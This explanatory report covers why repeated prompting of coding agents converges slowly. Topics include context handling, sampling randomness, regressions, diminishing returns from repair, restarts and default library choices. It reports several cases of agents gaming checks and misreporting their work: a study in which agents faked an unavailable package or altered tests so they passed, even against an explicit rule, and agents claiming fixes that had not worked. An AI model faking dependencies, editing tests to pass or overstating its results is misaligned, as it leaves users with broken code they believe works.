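# Repeated prompting of language models in multi-step programming: slow convergence, context drift and unrelated changes

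## How a model works on a program over many requests

People who build software with a language model usually describe a program, try the result, ask for a change and try again. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and because program code is text, it can write new code and change existing code. Building software this way has spread quickly. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents, which are tools that let a model edit files directly. They estimated that between 22.20% and 28.66% of the projects had adopted one by February 2026.

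Many people who program by repeatedly prompting a model find that it makes the change they asked for but also switches to a different library, rewrites a module or breaks a button. The possible causes of these side effects depend on what text the model receives at each step and what stays on the disk afterwards.

### A single call to the model

A model produces its output one token at a time, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Columbia University's *Generation*, a set of course notes, gives the basic step as

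y_t ~ p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where x is the input and y_1 to y_{t−1} are the tokens produced so far. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the drawn token counts as given for the next draw. The loop stops at a special end token or at a length limit.

Suppose a Python file needs a database and the output so far ends in the word "import". The model might give one database library a probability of 0.6 and another 0.3 (the numbers are made up). Random sampling would then pick the second library three times in ten, and every later token would continue a file that already uses it, so one early choice can determine much of the program. Always taking the most likely token removes this randomness in principle, but in large deployed systems tiny rounding differences can still lead to different text,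 according to a Columbia University footnote.

A language model keeps nothing between requests. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, describes language models as stateless, which means that the surrounding program has to rebuild and resend the relevant information before every request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that to continue a conversation, the caller sends the first message, the model's reply and the new message together. The caller can even make up the earlier reply, and the model will continue from it because it has no record of its own to compare it with. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's server store the conversation for a few minutes so that the caller sends only what is new, but the model still has only the text to work from.

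A model's context is all the text it has when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum size of the context, counting both input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory, as distinct from the much larger body of text the model was trained on.

In a long conversation the context fills up. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, sends the whole conversation with each new message, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the number of calls. If every call adds 2,000 tokens, the hundredth call sends 200,000, and the hundred calls together send about ten million. Codex saves computation by reusing earlier results for the unchanged beginning of the text, but this does not shorten the context. When the context nears its limit, the software replaces the conversation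 so far with a shorter substitute, a step called compaction.

### From chat to coding agent

In an ordinary chat, the model answers a request for a program by writing it out. The user copies it into a file, runs it, and pastes any error message back into the chat. If the user then asks for a change, the model may well write out the whole program again, generating every line afresh, including those the user didn't want changed.

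A coding agent works on the files themselves. Robbes and colleagues define it as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a given goal. The tools are ordinary computer operations, such as listing the files in a folder, reading or editing a file, or running a command. To use a tool, the model outputs structured text that names the tool and its inputs. Another program recognises this text, carries out the operation and adds the result to the transcript, which is the running record of messages, tool calls and results. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* notes that, without tools, the model can only respond with text.

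The program that does all this is called the harness. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) uses the word for the layer that runs the tools, manages the context, enforces safety rules and keeps the state of the work from one turn to the next. Products such as Claude Code and Codex CLI are harnesses in this sense, and the model inside them is a separate component that users can often swap. The workspace is the set of project files the agent works on, in their current state.

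Valente built a very small harness named Ark to study how these systems work. Its main loop is 18 lines long. In each round, the loop gets the next action from the model. If the action names a tool, Ark runs the tool and stores the output. If the action is "finish", Ark takes the proposed change and stops. A limit on the number of rounds ends runs in which the model never returns "finish".

Much of the behaviour that users attribute to the model depends on the harness. Ark sends the model only the four most recent steps in full, plus a short list of which files it has read, which searches it has made and whether it has run the tests. Codex sends everything until space runs short. The same model could therefore have a file's exact contents in its context under Codex but only the file's name under Ark. Early versions of Ark sometimes proposed edits to files the model had never read, so Valente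 added a standing instruction that it must read a file before modifying it.

### One turn, step by step

A turn is one request from the user and everything the agent does in response. Anthropic's example, the request "fix the failing tests", shows the usual order of steps.

The agent first runs the project's tests to find out which ones fail, and the harness adds the error messages to the context. It then makes more tool calls to find and read the source files involved. In a large project, the agent reads only a small part of the code, and the files it does not open are not in the context unless an earlier turn added them.

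Planning runs alongside the rest of the work. In many agents, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. Ark's instructions require a brief "thought" before each action. The plan is text like the rest of the output, and once written it becomes part of the context the model uses to generate later tokens.

Then the agent edits the files and runs the tests again. If something still fails, the new error message goes into the context and the agent tries again. The number of tool calls varies widely. Ark needed 7.1 on average for small maintenance tasks, while Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

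The turn ends when the model sends the user a message, such as "I added the file you asked for", instead of making another tool call. Bolin observes that a software agent's main output is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. The closing message is more sampled text, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it matches the files.

The transcript and the workspace both carry over from one turn to the next. A session is a series of turns that share one transcript. When the user opens a new session, the agent starts without the old conversation, but the files are as the last session left them. The transcript can also stop matching the files within a session. If a Claude Code user switches to another branch of the project, which is a parallel version of its files, the files change but the conversation stays the same, so the transcript may describe code that is no longer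 there.

### Patches, tests and regressions

Programmers describe a change to a program as a patch. GNU's *Comparing and Merging Files* (2023), the manual for a standard set of comparison tools, uses "diff" or "patch" for the set of line differences between two files. It compares applying a patch to adding that difference to the old file to get the new one. In the common notation, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added line.

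Take a function that adds up a list of prices. It uses Python's built-in sum, which starts from the number 0. That causes trouble if the shop stores its prices as special money objects that Python cannot add to a plain number, so a programmer makes the function start from the first price instead:

```
-    return sum(prices)
+    return sum(prices[1:], prices[0])
```

A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and checks the result, and a test suite is a project's collection of tests. The suite for this project includes the following:

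```
def test_total():
    assert total([4, 6]) == 10
```

The test passes with the old line and with the new one. But the patch has a second effect:

```
before the patch:  total([]) gives 0
after the patch:   total([]) stops with an error
```

An empty list has no first price, so a customer with an empty basket now gets an error page. This is a regression, meaning behaviour that worked before a change and fails after it. The patch does what the programmer wanted and the test suite passes, but the suite only checks behaviour that somebody thought to test.

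In Valente's trials, Ark caused a regression when asked to rename a product search function and update every place that used it. Ark changed the function and the test it could see but missed other places, and one module still depended on the old name. The visible tests passed, but the tests hidden from Ark, which Valente ran after it had finished, failed with an import error. This shows that even a request as narrow as a rename can break a file not mentioned in the request. Valente ran ten tasks once each with one fairly small model, so the trials can't show how often this happens.

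### An invented example: the expense tracker

In this invented example, a user asks a coding agent for a small expense tracker and then makes four follow-up requests in the same session.

| Turn | What the user asks for | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A web page for entering expenses, each with an amount, a date and a category, plus a list of them and a button that exports the list to a spreadsheet file | Builds it in Python. Storage uses sqlite3, the database library that comes with Python. Dates are plain text such as 2026-03-14, and a few short functions handle them. |
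| 2 | The newest expenses at the top | Changes one line. |
| 3 | Monthly totals | Adds the totals. Also replaces sqlite3 with SQLAlchemy, a library that the user has to install separately, throughout the storage code. |
| 4 | A filter by date range | Adds the filter. Also rewrites all the date handling around a new class, including the parts that the filter does not use. |
| 5 | More than one category per expense | Replaces the single category field with a list and updates the form, the page and the totals. The export code still looks for the old field, and the button now stops with an error. |

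After every turn, the agent correctly reports that the feature is in place and the tests pass. But no test covers the export button, so the user doesn't find out that it is broken until the end of the month.

AI Weekender's *How Coding Agents Actually Work Under the Hood* gives a first-hand account of a small interface change that passed all its tests but broke something elsewhere in the app. The developer asked for a repair several times, and each time the agent replied that it had made changes, but the fault remained. The developer eventually rolled everything back and started over.

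The expense tracker shows three symptoms: a swapped tool in turn 3, a changed approach in turn 4 and a broken unrelated part in turn 5. The user requested none of these changes, but they differ in severity. After the database library changed, and again after the new date code arrived, the program still did everything the user had asked for. Those changes left the user with longer patches to review, an extra library to maintain and code that no longer looked familiar. The broken export button is worse, because the user asked for the export in turn 1 and never withdrew the request, so the program no longer met an active requirement. The export seemed unrelated to the user, but in the code it shared a field with the categories.

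The three problems may well have different causes. The agent may have switched database libraries because the original choice had dropped out of the context by turn 3, which would fit the common guess that agents lose track as a conversation grows. Random sampling from the model's probabilities could also have caused the switch, even with the whole conversation still in context. The agent never opened the export file, which is enough to explain the broken export button. A new session with the same files and the same fifth request could break it in the same way.

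Records of real use give some reason to doubt that all problems in repeated prompting have the same cause. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. It attributed 4.30% of those episodes to lost context, 10.20% to the agent going beyond the stated scope, and 17.82% to faulty code. The figure for lost context is rough because a language model sorted the episodes, agreeing with human experts about causes 72% of the time, and more than a quarter of the episodes had no cause identifiable from the log.

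## What convergence means and why it takes many attempts

A session has converged when the workspace meets every active requirement and stays unchanged in later turns. A requirement is active if the user has asked for it and not withdrawn it. The expense tracker session hadn't converged by turn 5 because the export button was broken. A session also hasn't converged if the program works but the agent keeps refactoring it.

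"Iterating" can mean three things. Retrying means sending the same request again from the same files and hoping for a better result. Repairing means keeping the failed result and telling the model what went wrong, usually by passing on an error message. Adding a requirement changes what counts as finished. Users often mix these in one message, such as "the filter still doesn't work, and can you also show the year?" Most experiments on retrying and repairing hold the goal fixed, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a project with growing requirements will converge.

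### Retries and the 1/p rule

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, whatever happened in the attempts before it. The chance that the first success comes on attempt m is then

P(m) = (1 − p)^(m−1) · p

and the average number of attempts is 1/p. A request with p = 0.5 takes two attempts on average, and one with p = 0.1 takes ten. The spread is wide. At p = 0.3 the average is 3.3 attempts, but about 12% of users would still see six failures in a row.

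The rule needs every attempt to have the same p and no attempt to affect another. Neither condition holds well for coding agents.

Tasks differ greatly in difficulty. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded agent runs on issues from real software projects, with repeated attempts at many of them. It measured how consistently attempts at the same task ended the same way, on a scale where 1 means they always did. The score was at least 0.71 for all four combinations of model and harness. An average p across tasks is therefore misleading. If one task has p = 0.9 and another has p = 0.01, the average is about 0.46, which suggests roughly two attempts, but the first task needs 1.1 attempts on average and the second needs 100.

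A smaller experiment on real Python bugs shows the same pattern. In *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retried 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, five times each from the original files. One retry got no information about the failure, and the other four got different kinds of notes. Between 29.8% and 39.8% of the retries succeeded, depending on the notes. All five retries failed for 63 of the 181 failures, and all five succeeded for 17. If the failures had all been equally hard, those counts would have been about 19 and about one.

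Random sampling varies a model's output from run to run, but even a fresh attempt can repeat an old mistake. *SWE-Trail* (2026) describes a bug on which five separate attempts all made the same one-line edit, didn't test it, and failed.

Attempts within one session depend on each other more directly, since each one starts from the reasoning and edits of the previous one. This can raise p, because an error message may show where the fault is. It can also lower p, because a wrong diagnosis stays in the text the model continues from, and a half-finished edit stays in the files. For a user on the fourth try in one session, 1/p is a rough guide at best.

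### A simple model of fixing and breaking

Even a high success rate on each request doesn't guarantee convergence, because a turn can also break code that worked. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers.

A project has n requirements, of which k are currently broken. Each turn targets one broken requirement and fixes it with chance f. The same turn also breaks each working requirement with chance b. There are n − k working requirements, so the number of broken ones changes on average by

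b(n − k) − f

per turn. Let n = 20, f = 0.8 and k = 3. If b = 0.02, the average change is 0.34 − 0.8 = −0.46, and the project makes steady progress. If b = 0.05, the average change is 0.85 − 0.8 = +0.05, so the project gets very slightly worse, although four turns in five do what the user asked.

With b = 0.05, the project doesn't collapse, because the more requirements are broken, the fewer are left to break. Fixing and breaking balance at k = n − f/b, which here is 20 − 16 = 4, so the number of broken requirements fluctuates around four. It eventually reaches zero by chance, but only after about sixty turns on average. To the user, the agent seems to keep fixing things and never finish.

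If the harness rejects every turn that breaks something and restores the files, a turn counts only if it fixes its target and breaks nothing. The chance of that is f(1 − b)^(n−k). With b = 0.05, it is about 0.33 when three requirements are broken and 0.30 when only one is. By the 1/p rule, the three repairs take about 3.0, 3.1 and 3.3 turns.

| Chance of breaking each working requirement | Turns that break something | Average turns to clear three broken requirements |
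|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | kept | about 7 |
| 0.05 | kept | about 60 |
| 0.05 | rejected | 9 or 10 |

In the last row, the harness discards about two thirds of the turns, but the project still finishes far sooner. Real test suites are less complete than this. The expense tracker had no test for its export button, so this kind of rule would have accepted the turn that broke the button.

The model may also explain why larger projects are harder to finish. Near completion, progress requires b to be below f/n, which is 0.04 for 20 requirements and 0.008 for 100. Real breakage is probably less even, since a turn that changes only the date code is unlikely to break the login page. Features that share code, as the categories and the export did, also tend to break together.

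The assumption that f is constant is probably the least realistic. In repair experiments, the chance of a fix falls quickly from one attempt to the next.

### How quickly repair stops paying

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing programs with generating more from scratch, using the same total number of programs for each approach. With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, ten first drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 independent programs. Two first drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 independent programs. Starting from a variety of drafts helped more than repairing each one more times.

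Olausson and colleagues suspected that repair was limited mainly by the model's ability to diagnose faults. When human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the faults, the share of repaired programs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. These models are now long out of date, but it is still right to compare repair with fresh samples.

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, tried to put the decline into a formula. They gave 18 models up to six attempts at HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and fitted the effectiveness of attempt t to

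E(t) = E₀ · e^(−λt)

where E₀ is the starting effectiveness and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness halves every ln(2)/λ attempts. For GPT-3.5 Turbo λ was 1.33, a half-life of about half an attempt. For Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, it was 0.34, a half-life of about two attempts. The formula fitted 13 of the 18 models very well. It couldn't describe Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved every problem within about two attempts and left no curve to fit.

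Easy faults get fixed first, so the ones left for later rounds are harder. A decline in fixes from round to round therefore doesn't show that models get worse at debugging as they go on.

In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), each round of repair fixed a smaller share of the remaining failures than the one before. Arimbur gave seven models from 2024 and 2025 up to four rounds of repair, with the error message from each failed run. The models had 229 initial failures on HumanEval in total. The first round fixed 34% of these, the second 14% of what remained, the third 12% and the fourth 4%. This left 110 failures, compared with about 43 if every round had fixed 34%.

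Part of this is certainly that easier errors get fixed first. Models repaired about 77% of the errors where a program used an undefined name, which the error message identifies exactly, but only about 45% of the failures where the program ran and gave a wrong answer. In other cases, the model seems to move from one failure to another without making progress. On one problem, Llama 4 Maverick produced a wrong answer, then an undefined name, then two more wrong answers, and finally a program that ran out of time.

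Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, extended the curves to ten repair steps. They tested four existing tools and a plain chat loop with three low-cost models on writing code, writing tests and translating code between languages. Most of the gain came in the first three or four steps, and almost none came after five to seven. They didn't repeat every run, so the percentages are imprecise, but the curves had the same shape for all three models.

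Their most useful comparison is between two versions of one tool. The first repair step raised the number of completed tasks by 4.6% when the first prompt included the tests, and by 871% when it didn't, because the model was then getting essential information for the first time. After that step, the number of completed tasks levelled off in both versions. Repair seems to help mostly when it gives the model new information, and a third error message much like the first two adds little.

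Better feedback doesn't remove the plateau. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten tries at questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. After each wrong answer, another model that had the correct answer, and often a worked solution, explained the mistake without giving the answer away. Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed. On problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below what they would have reached if they had used all the feedback.

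Jiang and colleagues then classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made after ten rounds. Between 62.8% and 100% of them, depending on the test and the version of the model, came from a failure to use clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often went back to the option they had picked first. Drawing 25 answers at a time and discarding those already known to be wrong helped only partly. Neither overconfidence nor familiarity with the subject explained the pattern. None of the tasks involved code, so the result applies to programming only by analogy, but it makes it hard to attribute the plateau entirely to vague error messages.

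Coding agents can run their own tests and explore the project, so they have more ways to get new information than the models in these experiments, but they still get stuck. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line agents, reports that the agent stopped immediately in only 18% of failed recoveries. In the other 82%, it continued without real progress, often repeating the same unsuccessful strategy or repairing the wrong problem.

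### When a fresh start beats another repair

A fresh start can mean clearing the transcript, restoring the original files, or both. Most experiments use both, which is more drastic than opening a new session on the current version of a project.

The best evidence for restarting comes from small problems. Adnan and Kuhn had nine models restart from the problem statement partway through their six attempts, with no attempts added. Restarting when effectiveness was expected to have fallen by half improved the final scores of seven models, and raised Llama 3.1 8B's from 72.6% to 82.3%. Waiting until it was expected to have fallen by 80% improved all nine. Each problem was a single function, so restarting discarded almost no work.

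Newer models weaken the case even there. Arimbur compared five attempts with repair against five independent attempts. Independent attempts did better for the smallest model (79.9% against 76.8%), but repair did better for two larger models, tied for a third, and used fewer tokens for all four. The two methods also used different amounts of randomness, which may account for some of the difference.

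For agents on real projects, abandoning a run early is usually a mistake. Srinivasan and colleagues used the recorded runs to work out what would have happened if a monitor had stopped and restarted some of them after 20,000 tokens, with a limit on total tokens. In one setting with a limit of 75,000, letting every run continue solved 28.7% of the tasks, while restarting the half that looked least promising solved 20.7%. Continuing did better in 216 of 224 settings. A restarted agent has to explore the project again with fewer tokens left. The monitor was also no better than chance at picking which runs to stop. Given a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, it ranked them correctly at that stage about half the time.

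After a confirmed failure the choice is more open, since there is no successful run left to interrupt. The experiment by Ye and colleagues tests this fairly directly, because all the retries began from the original files and only the notes differed. Retries with no notes fixed 29.8% of the failures, while retries with the transcript of the failed attempt fixed 39.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but it doesn't suggest that an old transcript ruins the next attempt. One reason for the gap may be that 30.9% of retries without notes ended without editing any source file, compared with 13.8% of those with the transcript.

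Successful retries that used the transcript may have broken other parts of the program more often. When Ye and colleagues ran the full test suites on the successful retries, 11 of 71 with the transcript and 3 of 54 without it failed tests that the correct fix passes. Seeing how the last attempt failed may lead the model to write a patch aimed narrowly at the visible tests. This is only weak evidence, because the numbers are small and the researchers added the check after seeing the main results. Still, a higher success rate on the requested fix can hide damage to the rest of the program.

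Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, tested a compromise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source projects. A small monitor stopped runs that looked likely to fail, and a new run began with an empty transcript. In one version the new run got nothing from the old one. In the other it could inspect the old edits and switch them on or off, with a warning that nobody had verified them. The model Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the issues without restarts, 66.8% with the plain restart and 71.8% with the optional edits. Of the runs that the monitor had stopped by mistake, 27.5% failed after a plain restart, against 8.8% when the old edits were available. Restarting with the optional edits used 43.8% more tokens than a normal run, while the plain restart used 18.2% more.

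Wang and colleagues chose edits over a written summary because they had noticed that long summaries tied the new run to the old reasoning. Ye and colleagues saw little harm of that kind. Retries with a model-written lesson succeeded 37.2% of the time, close to the rate for retries with the full transcript. How much a summary misleads probably depends on whether its diagnosis is right.

After a failed attempt, giving the agent a new plan may help more than clearing its context. *PAUSE* (2026) supplied a new repair plan for each of 223 failed runs. When the agent resumed from just before its first edit, with its old investigation still in context, it solved 79 of the 223. A fresh agent given the same plans solved 81 but took twice as many model calls. Evidently the agent could still use its old investigation once it had a different plan.

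A fresh start makes most sense when tests have shown that an attempt failed, two or three repairs have produced no new information, and the lost work is easy to redo. In a larger project, returning to the last working version is usually better than starting over. *Returning to Development States* (2026) describes saving the full state of the agent's machine at intervals and starting a new agent from a promising earlier state. This restores installed packages and databases too, whereas ordinary version control restores only the files it tracks.

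If several fresh attempts fail in the same way, another one will probably fail too, so the next attempt needs to do something different. In the case of the repeated one-line edit, *SWE-Trail* had the agent propose eight possible next actions whenever it reached the point where it had got stuck before. One proposal was to run a test, which provided the missing evidence. Four of the five new attempts fixed the bug.

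## Why each attempt may choose a different approach or tool

Two fresh attempts at the same request, starting from the same files, can produce programs with different designs and libraries. This is partly due to random sampling and partly because the request usually leaves most of the design open, so a small random difference can lead to another acceptable program.

### Randomness, even at temperature zero

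A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. The model gives each possible next token i a score y_i, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(y_i/T) / Σ_j e^(y_j/T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%, and at T = 0.2 it has 99%. At T = 0 the software simply takes the highest-scoring token.

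A model's output often varies even when the prompt stays the same. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, gave ChatGPT 829 programming problems five times each and ran the resulting programs. At the default temperature of 1, for 47.56% of the HumanEval problems and 75.76% of a set of competition problems, no test produced the same output from all five programs. At temperature zero, the shares were still 18.29% and 43.64%.

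Those results come mainly from GPT-3.5, but later models varied too. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times at temperature zero on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. On some sets, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. Longer answers varied more, which suggests that generated code may also vary more. When they ran one model on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, the variation disappeared.

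The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The errors inside a language model are far smaller, but they can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

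Yuan and colleagues tested four models on twelve combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). For one small reasoning model at temperature zero, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the twelve combinations. On easy coding problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 1.67 points, but that of output length was about 5,500 tokens, so the model evidently wrote quite different text while achieving similar scores. Calculating with more precise numbers removed most of the variation.

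Yuan and colleagues attributed changes in the order of additions to the timing of parallel calculations on the processor. Thinking Machines rejected this explanation because repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results. It attributed the changes to batch size instead. A server adds numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, so one user's output can depend on how many other people are using the service.

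To test the idea, Thinking Machines sent a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the calculations kept the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the change slowed a separate speed test from 26 seconds to 42. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that this fix still gives different results on different kinds of processor, and proposes one that doesn't.

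Few people who use coding agents can apply either fix, and some can't set the temperature at all. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 has no temperature setting.

Coding agents have more opportunities to diverge than a model answering one question, because each action changes what the model reads next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) recorded 60,000 runs by three models on SWE-bench Verified. Runs on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then used different strategies. Even at temperature zero, the share of issues solved had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points between runs with identical settings.

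Stable scores don't rule out this kind of variation, because an average over many applications can stay almost the same even when the programs differ. *EvoWeb* (2026), a test in which agents extend web applications over ten requests, repeated its full evaluation three times for several models. The overall score, averaged over 32 applications, had a standard deviation of only 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

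### One request, many acceptable programs

The first request for the expense tracker didn't specify a database, so the agent could have used sqlite3, SQLAlchemy or a plain text file. A test that saves an expense and reads it back would pass with any of them. Both versions of Feynman's birthplace were true and the difference hardly mattered, but when two database libraries are almost equally likely, the agent's choice can change every function that stores or reads data.

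Attempts can vary a lot even when a model strongly prefers one tool. Suppose a model picks its usual tool with probability 0.9 and an alternative with probability 0.1. Two runs then make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If a program needs ten independent choices like this, two runs agree on all ten only about 14% of the time.

A vague request can also leave open what the agent should act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on 69 families of server and deployment tasks, varying how clear the instructions were. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instructions left the target unclear.

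A clear requirement doesn't always determine which approach an agent takes. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) defines a failure in which an agent identifies an option that meets a requirement, then commits to one that doesn't, for a reason it finds acceptable. The agent has then changed its approach within a single attempt, and the user may see only the final version.

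### Which tools models pick by default

When the user doesn't name a tool, models tend to use the same few. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) asked eight models, all now old, to write the initial code for various projects, 100 times per project. For the database project, every model used SQLAlchemy in at least 99% of its answers. For projects that needed high performance, where Python is usually a poor fit, the models used Python in 58% of cases and never used Rust. The tools the models recommended when asked for advice were a weak guide to the ones they used.

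Coding agents choose with an existing project in front of them, and their defaults depend on it. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, collected 2,430 responses to requests such as "add user authentication" in four small projects. They reset the files between requests and never named a tool. The choice of database library differed by project and by model version:

| Project | Model | Most common database library |
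|---|---|---|
| New Python project, from Twist and colleagues | Eight older models | SQLAlchemy, 99–100% |
| Python web service, from Ong and Vikati | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 | SQLModel, 67–77% |
| JavaScript web application, from Ong and Vikati | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Prisma, 79% |
| The same JavaScript application | Claude Opus 4.5 | Drizzle, 60% |
| The same JavaScript application | Claude Opus 4.6 | Drizzle, 100% |

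The JavaScript figures come from at most 15 answers per model, but Prisma's drop from 79% to zero is unlikely to be due to chance. A developer who switches models halfway through a project could therefore get a different default tool for the same request.

Repeating the same request can also change which tool a model picks. In Ong and Vikati's survey, three runs with the same model, project and wording all picked the same tool 73% of the time. The figure was 93% for package managers, which install libraries, 60% for database libraries and 40% for tools that send live updates to a web page. Rewording a request changed the most commonly picked tool in about 24% of cases. Some of those changes would probably have happened without the rewording, so the effect of phrasing alone is likely to be smaller.

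Only 136 of the 2,430 responses asked a clarifying question instead of giving a clear pick. In another 252, the agent's main choice was to write its own solution without a third-party tool. These counts are approximate because Claude Code itself extracted the picks from the responses.

The company that makes an agent can also influence its defaults. In later tests, Amplifying (2026), which published the survey, found that OpenAI's agent Dots defaulted to OpenAI's own platform when building apps. Another agent, Muse, used four different combinations of tools across its apps.

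### How an agent comes to swap a tool mid-project

A default matters most at the start of a project. Swapping a tool later means going against existing code, and agents seem to do this less often than the complaints suggest. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found that only 1.3% of the agent-submitted changes it examined added a new library. For Python, the figure was 2.8%. These figures leave out swaps between libraries the project already had and those the developer undid before submitting the work.

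Even a rare library swap can do serious harm. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) lists bugs, slower performance, security holes and continuing maintenance among the problems a new library can bring. An ordinary test of the requested feature won't reveal most of these.

An agent may switch tools because the original won't install. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, tested this under artificial conditions, using small projects that needed a package the agent had no legitimate way to get. The agent wrote a fake version of the package or altered the tests so that they passed in all 16 runs without a rule against doing so, and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit rule in the prompt.

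When Matter removed publicly available components from three real projects, the same harness restored them correctly. The fakes appeared when the real package was unavailable. In a separate small harness with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem, neither of two models faked anything in 16 runs. The experiment didn't measure a milder form of this substitution, in which an agent replaces one real library with another.

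Users also suggest that an agent replaces a tool in a new session because it can't see why the old one was chosen. The evidence for this is mainly their own accounts. Code seldom explains such choices, but an agent can follow a convention without knowing the reason for it.

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how existing code affects which approach an agent chooses, using 5,625 trials, each in a new session. Four agents added a feature to a small web service. They could write the feature in either of two acceptable ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. With no examples in the project, they chose the same default in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing code used the other approach, they followed it in 359 of 360.

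That result also counts against the idea that a model's default simply outweighs a project's convention. The agents in those trials had instructions to follow existing conventions, and real harnesses may include similar ones. Amplifying's *how ai coding agents choose your stack* quotes an instruction in Claude Code to "use existing libraries and utilities". But the pattern mostly held without such an instruction in four open-source projects, where the agents matched the nearby code in all 945 usable trials on error handling and in 85% of those on response format.

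Agents were much less likely to follow a convention when the examples of it were further from the new code. In the small web service, agents adopted a pattern in 96% of trials when three example files for the feature's own type of data used it. When the three examples were in files for a neighbouring type of data, they adopted it in only 4%, because they followed the nearer files, which showed the opposite pattern. In one case, moving two examples to different files raised adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15. Zhu and colleagues didn't test libraries, but if a project uses sqlite3 in one place and SQLAlchemy in another, an agent may well choose whichever is closer to the new code.

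An agent also has to read the existing code before it can follow the same approach. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents read 83.6% of the relevant project code in the first turn of a session but only 35.4% by the fifth. An agent that reads less can more easily add a second way of doing something the project already does, even within one session.

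A short written rule seems to be the best protection. When Zhu and colleagues wanted agents to depart from the existing code, a rule stating the choice and its priority worked in 59 of 60 trials, while a code example worked in 38. In the open-source projects, adding a rule to the standing instructions file that the harness loads raised the number of successful trials from 0 to 117 out of 120. The rule in Matter's experiment worked far less well, probably because obeying it meant failing the task. A rule such as "use sqlite3 for storage" should therefore also tell the agent to stop and report if sqlite3 doesn't work.

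### When variety helps

Variation between attempts can be useful if the user makes several and keeps the best. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of issues on a single attempt. At least one of five attempts succeeded on 52.9% of issues, and all five succeeded on 15.5%.

As with the retries in the previous section, difficulty varied between issues. The agent failed all five times on almost half of them, and variation between attempts affected the outcome only on the 37% where some attempts succeeded and others failed. Devstral 2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% of issues in one attempt, 76.2% in at least one of five attempts and 49.1% in all five.

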